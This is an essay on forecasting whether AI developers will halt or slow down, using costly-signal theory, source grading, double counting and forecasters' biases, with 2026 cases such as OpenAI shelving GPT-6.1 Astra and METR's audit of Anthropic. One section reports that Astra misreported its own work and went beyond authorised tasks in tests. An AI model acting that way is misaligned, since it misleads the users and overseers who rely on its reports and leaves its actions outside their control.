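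A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive to imitate for an actor without the claimed intention. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives an example. Some workers produce 2 and others 1, and employers can't tell them apart. Getting a qualification costs the less productive workers $y$ and the others only $y/2$. If employers pay 2 to people with the qualification and 1 to everyone else, the qualification raises pay by 1, so when $y$ is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers will get it. The signal works only if it costs pretenders more, so a forecaster should ask what an act would have cost a developer that didn't care about safety.

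James Fearon applied the idea to governments in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands by making a public commitment that will lose it support if it backs down. A developer sinks costs by giving up sales. A safety pledge ties a developer's hands only if breaking the pledge would harm the developer, and Anthropic's rewrite of its pledge to pause suggests that it expected to withstand the consequences of dropping it.

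### What each kind of evidence costs to fake

The table lists evidence roughly from the easiest to fake to the hardest. A system card is the report on testing and risks that a developer publishes with a model.

| Evidence | Cost of faking it | Who produces it, and what they gain | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' statements | Almost none | The company, which gains goodwill | What would change the speaker's mind |
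| Published policies | Low while the company can rewrite them | The company, which gains a reputation for caution | Who can grant exceptions |
| Leaks | Low for the source, higher for a newspaper that checks | An insider, whose motive may be a grievance or a bargaining aim | The motive and the context |
| System cards and risk reports | High for false statements, low for omissions | The company, which gains trust and some legal protection | Tests with awkward results |
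| Spending and hiring | High once the money has gone | The company, which also gets useful staff and tools | What it would have bought anyway |
| Resignations | Pay and career | An employee, who may gain attention | Why colleagues stayed |
| Outside audits | High if the auditor can publish freely | The auditor, which gains influence and future access | What the company withheld |
| Cancelled releases | Lost sales | The company, which gains trust | How well the product would have sold |

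This order is a judgement, and some cases will be exceptions. For example, leaked board minutes can be better evidence than an audit that the company edited.

Published policies are near the top partly because few people notice when they change. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model with third-level safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that by then the company had defined which capabilities would require the fourth level, but not the detailed warning signs it had also promised. The company called the 2023 policy outdated. It had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF but hadn't flagged it in its main list of revisions.

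Risk reports can be informative even though companies write them about themselves. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credited Anthropic with disclosing alarming things in August 2026 that it could have kept quiet, on the assumption that it wasn't omitting the worst. That caveat mattered because METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared the public report with a private version and other internal data and found differences. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's progress was speeding up.

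It is important to separate spending from promises to spend. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI pledged to invest more in safeguards, but that pledge is still only a statement until the company has hired the people or bought the computers.

Resignations are good evidence of what someone believes. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Few people would give that up for a belief they didn't hold. His resignation is weaker evidence that he was right, because many colleagues with similar information stayed, though they also had equity to lose. Resigning can also bring rewards, such as publicity. Jasmine Sun said on ChinaTalk, a podcast about technology and policy, that the musicians Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers had posted about Coxon's warning.

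### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users about its work. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which Jain apparently didn't name.

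By cancelling the release, OpenAI gave up a product meant for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex the day before its annual developer conference. The model was also better in some ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* quotes Jain saying that it was less prone to giving up on hard tasks. The money OpenAI had already spent on training is not part of the signal, because it was spent whether or not the model was released.

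But OpenAI had other new models to sell. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, and expected to release others soon. If one of those includes most of what GPT-6.1 Astra could do, OpenAI has lost only the sales it would have made before that model's release.

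A company that cared only about profit might also have shelved this model. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work. Officials were already investigating OpenAI, and another incident could have led to lawsuits or hurt the share sale it was reportedly preparing. OpenAI had also paused its most capable models' use of tools inside the company, which may have made it awkward to release a new model built to use tools.

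These explanations reduce the likelihood ratio. Suppose the claim is that OpenAI will give up a lot of money for safety. If the claim is true, OpenAI might have an 80% chance of shelving a model with these test results. Someone who thinks a profit-driven company would do so only 10% of the time gets a ratio of 8. If the commercial reasons raise that 10% to 40%, the ratio falls to 2. These figures are invented, but people are most likely to misjudge the chance that a profit-driven company would shelve the model.

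### METR's report from inside Anthropic

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its report of 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. METR said it also wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

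thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the evidence available to the evaluators, which includes test scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency and computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld some data.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR called the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and an individual's speedup isn't the same as the company's, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

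METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before the report was made public. Under their agreement, METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether those conclusions depended on redacted material. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies develop AI faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

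A company would redact a report like this whether it was protecting trade secrets or hiding something embarrassing, so a forecaster can learn very little from the redactions about which kind of company Anthropic is.

People interpret the gaps in the report in opposite ways. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of runaway AI progress who wrote that the report "is missing too much", while thezvi thinks METR was implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. METR's own summary, available in German as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, partly supports the sceptic. In it, METR writes that much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible interpretations and that its team still disagreed. METR also admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

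METR's ties to AI companies may affect its reliability. It doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that AI companies give it access and tokens (free use of their models). METR labels most of its listed risk assessments as partnerships with the developer. The ones it did without company involvement covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. For closed models it needs cooperation, and a company could decline to invite it back. Mother Jones reports that one of the authors received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies.

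However, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR said the August report understated the acceleration. An evaluator that Anthropic controlled would be unlikely to publish such criticism. These reviews make METR's statements much stronger evidence than a company's own claims, although they can't show what METR might have left out.

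The main finding also isn't clearly against Anthropic's interests. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its products are improving twice as fast as before.

OpenAI soon published its own research on the same question. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI's data were richer and that, on a similar measure, its models' progress had sped up only slightly. Both findings could be true, since the companies may differ, but a forecaster shouldn't apply METR's figure to the whole industry.

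thezvi also argued that the METR report should have changed few people's minds, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same for months. Whether that's right depends on where people started. Give the report a likelihood ratio of 4 for the claim that Anthropic's progress has doubled. Someone who was already 90% sure goes to 97%, while someone at 30% goes to 63%. The second person makes a large update and is right to. thezvi's real complaint is that they should never have been at 30%.

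The report is better evidence of the danger that might push a developer to stop than of whether one will. Most of the speed-up it measured happened before Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September, so the speed-up is weak evidence about whether he meant it.

### The White House accord

In mid-September President Trump rejected AI guardrails (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026), and the same week he called the campaign for a slowdown a conspiracy. On 29 September he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It includes internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026; Forbes).

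Forecasters who took the first statement to mean "Trump will not agree to anything on AI safety" were wrong within about two weeks, but the narrower reading, "Trump will not support binding rules", still held. On the day of the signing, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. The apparent reversal is therefore partly a problem of wording, like the disputes over what counts as a pause.

The reversal should still lower the weight of Trump's next statement somewhat. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose he publicly rejects an agreement beforehand in 80% of the cases where he never signs one, and that he had rejected two of the ten agreements he did sign. His rejection then has a likelihood ratio of $0.80/0.20=4$ in favour of "no agreement". Adding the accord makes it three out of eleven, or 27%, and the ratio drops to 2.9. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, a rejection still raises the chance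 of no agreement, but to 75% instead of 80%.

If Trump suffered no visible political damage from changing course, then his earlier statement hadn't tied his hands in Fearon's sense, and he could abandon the accord just as easily.

Signing also required little of the companies, so what they do afterwards is better evidence. On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal systems similar to what its own risk staff have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the employees can publish assessments without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions for information such as customer data and model architecture. These terms restrict Anthropic much more than those of the November report, for which it could redact anything non-public.

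Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* presents Anthropic's choice of METR as honouring both the accord and a commitment by its chief executive, but he made that commitment on 12 September, before the accord existed. Anthropic would probably have admitted the evaluators anyway, so its doing so is weak evidence that the accord changes behaviour. A company that had made no earlier commitment would be a better test.

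### Grading sources

Intelligence analysts often grade reports with the Admiralty code, a system that NATO countries share. It uses a letter to rate the source's reliability and a number to rate the credibility of the information.

A source gets an A if analysts trust it completely, a C if they trust it to a fair degree and an E if they don't trust it at all. F means that they have no basis for judging it. The numbers work the same way. Information gets a 1 if other sources have confirmed it and a 5 if it is unlikely to be true, while a 6 means that nobody can tell.

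The two grades exist because a reliable source can pass on a mistake and an unreliable one can be right. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, use the informant Curveball to show that failing to evaluate sources can be disastrous. His invented claims about biological weapons supplied significant evidence for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

One source may also deserve different reliability letters on different topics. OpenAI gets an A on whether it has shelved a model, and perhaps a C on why. An anonymous employee with no track record gets an F, even if their claim is quite plausible.

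Analysts don't use the code very consistently. In a 1968 US Army study, Baker, McKendry and Mace found that most reports got matching grades, such as B2 or C3, so the second grade added little to the first. Michael Samet reported in 1975 that army officers attached quite different probabilities to the same grade, and that they relied more on the number than on the letter. Karvetski and Mandel dealt with this by asking each of their 227 participants to translate the grades into probabilities before reading any cases. Forecasters who share graded reports could do the same, or skip the grades and write down a likelihood ratio.

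### Five reports from one leak

Another problem is that the top grade for information, "confirmed by other sources", is easy to award when one newspaper has copied another. Suppose an anonymous employee tells a newspaper that a developer's board has secretly approved a full halt. A forecaster who had thought this 10% likely gives the story a likelihood ratio of 3. Four other outlets then repeat it.

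| How the forecaster treats the reports | Combined ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One leak, four copies | 3 | 25% |
| One leak, and each copy adds a little checking (1.1 each) | 4.4 | 33% |
| Five independent reports | 243 | 96% |

The bottom row multiplies together five ratios of 3. This is valid only if the reports are independent of each other once we know whether the board approved a halt. Here the four later reports would have appeared whether or not the employee was telling the truth. The correct ratio for each later report is how much more probable it is, *given the earlier reports*, if the board approved a halt than if it didn't, and for a pure copy that ratio is 1.

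People make this mistake even when the duplication is obvious. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment they ran with Irwin, in which people using a structured method tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent. Making the overlap more noticeable strengthened the tendency.

The coverage of GPT-6.1 Astra shows how to trace reports to their sources. The Wall Street Journal had the story first, and Rai, NDTV Profit and The Free Press Journal credit it. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) links to a Reddit thread about the story. Israel National News relies on CNBC, which confirmed the decision, and *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) also reports that OpenAI confirmed it. So there is no real doubt that OpenAI shelved the model. But everything in these articles about OpenAI's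 reasons comes from OpenAI, so they count as one report on that question.

Expert opinion can also lead to double counting. After METR's report, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their estimated dates for highly automated AI research several years earlier. Eli Lifland, one of them, said the report was the biggest single influence. Anyone who updates on the report and then on the new forecasts counts much of the same evidence twice.

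### Updating the example question

The example question stood at 30%. Taking the evidence in this section together as having a likelihood ratio of 2 gives

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70}\times2\approx0.86,\qquad\frac{0.86}{1.86}\approx46\%$$

The running example uses 46% from here on, again as an illustration.

The Astra decision alone does not justify the ratio of 2 for the example question. Its ratio of 2 was for the claim that OpenAI will give up a lot of money for safety, not the claim that a developer will halt. Suppose that before the decision there was a 50% chance that developers like OpenAI are willing to give up that money, and that the chance of a halt is 55% if they are and 5% if they aren't. The overall chance of a halt was then 30%. The decision raises the chance that they are willing to two thirds and the chance of a halt to 38%, so the ratio for the example question is only about 1.45.

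The remaining factor of about 1.4 has to come from METR. Its finding that progress has doubled suggests more danger, which can make developers stop. Its new access also makes progress and incidents harder to conceal, which in the racing models helps developers slow down together. The accord adds nothing to this factor because it is voluntary and doesn't require anyone to halt.

There are good arguments for a smaller ratio. OpenAI shelved the model after the same incidents that led to the pauses of 2026, and the 30% already includes those pauses as a halt. Jain's "extremely high bar" was for models that OpenAI ships to users, whereas the example question is about training. Holding back a release may even make a halt less likely, because it gives a worried company an easier alternative. Anthropic also had most of METR's evidence before METR did, and kept training. A forecaster convinced by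 these arguments might choose a ratio of 1.2, which gives 34%.

A ratio above 2 could be justified because developers rarely cancel a model on safety grounds, and OpenAI did so while also restricting its own training. A ratio of 3 would give 56%. The starting probability matters about as much as the choice of ratio. Starting from the 20% obtained by splitting the question by incident, a ratio of 2 gives only 33%.

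## Biases in judging developers and governments

Forecasters have to judge the likelihood ratio of a cancelled release for themselves, because they can't look it up. In the example question, a ratio of 1.2 gave a probability of 34% and a ratio of 3 gave 56%. Psychologists have measured several ways in which such judgements go wrong. Their experiments mostly used students and rarely concerned companies, so applying the results to AI developers involves some guesswork.

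### Explaining conduct by character

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave students an essay for or against Fidel Castro and asked what the writer really thought. They told some students that the writer had chosen a side freely, and others that the writer had to argue the side assigned. These are the average estimates from one of their three experiments, on a scale from 10 (against Castro) to 70 (for him):

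| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay |
|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 |
| Writer had no choice | 44.1 | 22.9 |

Even when the writers had no choice of side, students rated the beliefs of those on opposite sides 21 points apart, half the gap for writers who chose freely. Psychologists call this correspondence bias. Some gap may be reasonable, since a person who argues an assigned case well might partly believe it, but this one looks too large.

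The basic effect replicates well. For *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 psychology studies in dozens of laboratories and found a large effect in a similar essay task. The evidence does not support a popular extension of the idea, which psychologists long taught, that people explain their own acts by circumstances and other people's by character. Malle (2006) combined 173 studies in *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* and found an average difference close to zero.

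Forecasters make the same mistake when they sort developers into responsible and reckless ones. Someone who considers Anthropic the more careful company would have expected it to pause first in 2026, but OpenAI did. Both companies had also rewritten their safety frameworks to depend more on what rivals do. When two companies with different reputations act similarly under the same pressure, the pressure probably explains their behavior better than their character does.

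A forecaster can check how much a developer's name affects a forecast by writing out the facts with the name replaced by "Alder", making a forecast, and then putting the name back. If the forecast rises from 20% to 40%, the forecaster has treated the name as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, and should be able to point to past conduct that justifies it. In Jones and Harris's study, free choice made more difference to the pro-Castro ratings (15.5 points) than to the anti-Castro ones (5.5), because few Americans would have defended Castro unprompted. This suggests that the best evidence of a developer's character is conduct that it chose freely and that most of its rivals wouldn't have chosen.

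### Assuming that rivals think alike, or act as one

In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Ross, Greene and House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated that 62% of other students would agree too, while those who refused estimated that 67% would refuse. *Many Labs 2* replicated the effect with two other scenarios from the same paper.

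*Statistical Criteria for Establishing a Truly False Consensus Effect* (Dawes, 1989) objected that this may not be an error. A student who knows only their own choice has a sample of one, for which Laplace's rule, discussed earlier, gives $(1+1)/(1+2)=67\%$, almost exactly what the students said. People make a mistake when they keep relying on their own choice despite having better information. A safety researcher who would halt training at a 5% risk of disaster has little reason to think a chief executive would do the same, and can check what that chief executive did after earlier incidents.

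Robert Jervis described a different error in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He argued that governments see their rivals as more centralised and deliberate than those rivals are, and underestimate how threatening their own defensive measures look. Events on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, fit this description. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's authorisation, and some of President Kennedy's advisers thought the Kremlin had decided to escalate. The same day, another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Khrushchev asked whether it was a provocation.

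Jervis worked from diplomatic history, so his evidence shows that this happens but not how often. Nobody seems to have tested it on AI companies. Still, phrases like "OpenAI wants to race" hide a lot of disagreement. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months in which very large numbers of people die or someone overthrows the government. According to thezvi, Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape, but OpenAI was training its models at the time.

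A forecaster can catch this error by replacing "OpenAI" in each sentence of the reasoning with the people who would have to agree, such as the chief executive, a majority of the board and the largest investors. When an act appears hostile, it also helps to estimate how likely an accident or a compromise between factions would be to produce the same act.

### Believing detailed stories

In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability that both that and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen in 1983. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension and invasion. As Tversky and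 Kahneman explain in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the two events can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because whenever both happen, the suspension happens.

Each analyst saw only one version, so none of them could notice the contradiction. Hertwig and Gigerenzer also found, in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (1999), that people make the error much less often in a related problem when they are asked to count cases instead of judging a probability.

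*AI 2027*, a famous and detailed scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes China stealing the leading American company's model, an employee leaking a memo to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives voting on whether to slow down. Its writers knew that each of these details was unlikely. One of them, Eli Lifland, says in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. A reader who concludes that a leak will cause a slowdown is inferring more than the writers claimed.

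Lifland also describes the opposite danger, that a story can be too uneventful as a whole because its writer picks the most likely event at every step. If there is a 3% chance of an extraordinary event each month, this writer will never include one, even though the chance of at least one in two years is $1-0.97^{24}\approx52\%$.

A simple check is to estimate the probabilities of the detailed scenario and the general event at the same sitting. Suppose a forecaster who gives the example question 46% reads a scenario in which an OpenAI model breaks into a hospital network, senators demand action and OpenAI halts training for three weeks. If that scenario feels about 40% likely, only 6% is left for every other kind of halt, including all those by Anthropic and Google DeepMind after any other incident or none, which makes the 40% hard to defend.

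### Hope and fear

People usually expect the outcome they want. In *When Prophecy Bends* (1983), Granberg and Brent found that in US presidential elections from 1952 to 1980, about four times as many voters expected their preferred candidate to win as expected that candidate to lose. This doesn't prove that the wish caused the expectation, because voters may prefer likely winners or mostly know people who agree with them.

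Simmons and Massey (2012) came closer to a proper test in *Is Optimism Real?* They offered American football fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of one game. Even with $50 at stake, fans were much more likely to pick their own team than neutral fans were to pick it. But Krizan and Windschitl's earlier review, *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007), found consistent evidence of wishful thinking in only one type of experiment, in which people guess which card someone will draw.

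Fear can have a similar effect. In Johnson and Tversky's *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), people who had read a newspaper account of a tragic death gave higher estimates for many causes of death, including ones unrelated to the story.

Fear was common in AI forecasting in November 2026. After METR's report on Anthropic, *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry". This doesn't show that fear influenced his forecast, since an alarming forecast would frighten anyone who believed it. It is also hard to know in which direction an emotion would bias a forecast about conduct. Someone campaigning for a pause might overestimate its likelihood out of hope, or underestimate it out of dread.

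With enough scored forecasts, forecasters can check whether their hopes bias their predictions. Before each forecast, they note whether they want the event to happen. If, after a few years, the events they wanted had an average forecast of 40% but happened 25% of the time, while their other forecasts were about right, wishful thinking has probably raised their forecasts.

### Misremembering one's own forecasts

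Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of outcomes such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. They later asked the students to recall their estimates. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), they report that most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed hadn't. About two thirds showed this pattern after two weeks, and 84% after three to six months.

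Hindsight bias is well supported by research, though the effect is usually modest. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations.

People misremember other people's forecasts too. Many readers took *AI 2027* as its authors' best guess for when superhuman AI would arrive. In the AXRP interview, Lifland explains that the date was near Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that the median had moved later by the time they published. Even Lifland couldn't remember exactly what probability they had given to one detail, the AI's goals. ("Maybe 10% or 20%.")

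The remedy is to keep a dated record of forecasts that nobody can edit. It should include the reasons as well as the probability, since a forecaster who wrote "10%, because no developer will stop while its rivals continue" can't later claim to have expected OpenAI's partial pause. Anyone who says they foresaw the pauses of 2026 should be able to show a forecast made before August.

### Experts' excuses

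From the 1980s to the early 2000s, Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning About Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999), he reports that predictions experts made with at least 80% confidence came true only 45% of the time. When he went back to the experts, those who had been wrong rarely blamed their theories.

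Their excuses were similar whatever the subject. The table adapts five of them to an expert who had confidently predicted that a developer would halt in 2027:

| Excuse | What the expert says | When it is fair |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions not met | "I meant if there was a serious incident" | The forecast stated that condition |
| Outside shock | "Nobody could have foreseen the change of chief executive" | The expert would also discount a success that came about by surprise |
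| Almost right | "The board came within one vote" | There is independent evidence of the vote |
| Wrong about timing | "It will happen in 2028" | The expert had already given 2028 a substantial probability |
| The right mistake | "It was better to prepare for a halt" | It may justify the preparations, but not the probability |

Tetlock found that experts who had been right seldom applied to themselves the reasoning that experts used to excuse failed forecasts, for example by admitting that they had almost been wrong. This suggests asking whether an excuse for a failed forecast would have been just as available if the forecast had succeeded.

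Tetlock also measured how much experts changed their minds. They had estimated in advance how likely various events were if their own view was right and if a rival view was right, so he could use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much each failed prediction should have changed their beliefs. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reports that experts who relied on one big idea ("hedgehogs") made about 19% of the required change, and those who drew on many ideas ("foxes") made about 59%. No other team seems to have repeated this measurement on a similar scale, and it has no counterpart for forecasts about AI companies.

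When Tetlock had experts imagine detailed scenarios, their probabilities for competing outcomes tended to add up to more than 100%. This affected the foxes more, apparently because open-minded people can find too many scenarios plausible.

### Moving too late or too far

Forecasting that nothing will change is usually a good strategy. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander attributes his remaining chance of human-level AI arriving after 2045 partly to "a naive overapplication of the Nothing Ever Happens heuristic". The 0.1% chance that Metaculus forecasters gave a pause in late 2025 may partly reflect the same habit.

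Psychologists have found that people sometimes update their beliefs too little and sometimes too much. Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing*, describes a bag that is equally likely to hold 700 red chips and 300 blue ones or the reverse. Someone draws twelve chips, putting each one back, and gets eight red and four blue. Most people then put the chance that the bag is mostly red at 70% to 80%. The likelihood ratio is $(0.7/0.3)^4\approx30$, so the correct probability is about 97%. But Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence.

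The revisions of November 2026 are a good case for asking which mistake forecasters made. They concern what AI will be able to do, not what developers will do, but faster progress is one reason a developer might halt. The AI Futures Project had published its forecasts as it went along, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and later posts:

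| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the models behind *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| 10 November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

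A superhuman AI researcher is, roughly, one that a company would rather keep than a team of the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median forecast for when one will exist moved from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's findings imply AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

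thezvi thinks the movement came too late. He points out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's report, had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who models AI progress, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. One of the methods in the November update supports this criticism, because it extrapolates a graph that Anthropic had published itself and reaches late 2027 without METR's help. thezvi says he had already made his own major updates, which readers can check against his earlier posts.

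He also worries that some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, which is lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate.

Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR ruled out extra computing power for training as the main cause of the speed-up, but not extra computing power for experiments. According to Greenblatt's model, if computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone could explain a speed-up of 1.24.

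Tadepalli also doubts the large productivity gains that Anthropic's staff reported, which he and other commentators had used to explain METR's result. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, he calculates, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. In a survey by OpenAI, the median researcher would give up only 40% of their team to keep the latest AI instead of an older model, which implies a speedup factor of about 1.3. Tadepalli suspects that the wording also matters, because people who say they are 12 times as productive might hesitate to say they are 1,100% *more* productive.

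Several people revised their views substantially after reading the same METR report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called it the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made a "strong update" towards earlier dates. Their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself, and group conformity may have contributed to it.

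How far a forecaster should have moved depends on how much they trusted the measurement. Suppose someone was 80% confident in the old model, which gave such a speed-up a 4% chance, and thought that a faster model would give it 40%. If the measurement is exact, their confidence in the old model should fall to

$$\frac{0.80\times0.04}{0.80\times0.04+0.20\times0.40}\approx29\%$$

But METR's range went down to 1.3. If the forecaster thinks there was a 20% chance of a report like this even if the old model is right, because the measurement might be too high, their confidence falls only to 67%.

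The charge of lateness seems better supported, because the 1.5 estimate was public in September. It came from Anthropic, which is a reason to discount it but not to ignore it. Whether the November revisions went too far will be clearer by the end of 2027, but contrary evidence has already arrived. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eight days after the AI Futures update, contained the more modest figures that Mother Jones described. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's and Google's data to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than influential forecasts imply. A forecaster who moved by three years in response to METR should be willing to move back at least a few months in response to these.

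There is a way to detect both faults from a forecaster's record. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) show in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* that if someone updates correctly, the squared changes in their probability, added up until the question resolves, should average

$$p_0(1-p_0)$$

where $p_0$ is the first forecast. A forecast that starts at 30% should therefore produce 0.21 on average. If it goes straight to the outcome, the total is 0.49 when the event happens and 0.09 when it doesn't, and $0.3\times0.49+0.7\times0.09=0.21$. A forecaster who swings from 30% to 60%, back to 30% and up to 60% again has used 0.27 before the question has even resolved. One question proves nothing, but an average well above the expected figure over many questions is a sign of overreaction. A forecaster who moves too slowly will tend to have a total that is too low, and revisions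 that keep going in the same direction.

The 46% estimate for the example question has the fault Tadepalli criticizes. It rose because METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled, but it didn't fall when OpenAI found little change in its own progress. Giving OpenAI's finding an illustrative likelihood ratio of 0.8 lowers the odds from 0.86 to 0.69 and the probability to 41%, which the running example uses from here on.

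### Employees, investors, advocates and critics

Employees' forecasts about their own company can be useful even when they are biased in its favor. The best evidence comes from Google, one of the companies in the example question. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets in which staff at Google, Ford and a third company bet on outcomes at work. Prices at Google were too optimistic about the company, but experienced traders bet against the optimism. The markets at all three firms beat the firms' own experts, with a squared error up to 25% lower.

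Some evidence about investors comes from the banks that sell new shares. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, found that shares recommended by analysts at a bank that had helped to sell them did worse than shares recommended by analysts at other banks. This could matter for forecasts about OpenAI and Anthropic once banks are selling their shares.

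There is much less evidence on advocates and critics. Lifland and colleagues call for an urgent pause or slowdown, which might incline them towards early dates, but in December 2025 they published a model that put full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than their previous model had. Naam, who disagrees with them about the future, says AI forecasters and evaluators have often been "stunningly accurate". These are single cases and don't rule out bias in either group.

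Disclosing a connection doesn't show whether it biased anyone's judgement. Mother Jones reports that, according to METR, none of METR's employees held equity in Anthropic when the report came out, and a job offer like the one the report's co-author declined would now require recusal. The magazine also discloses that its own parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

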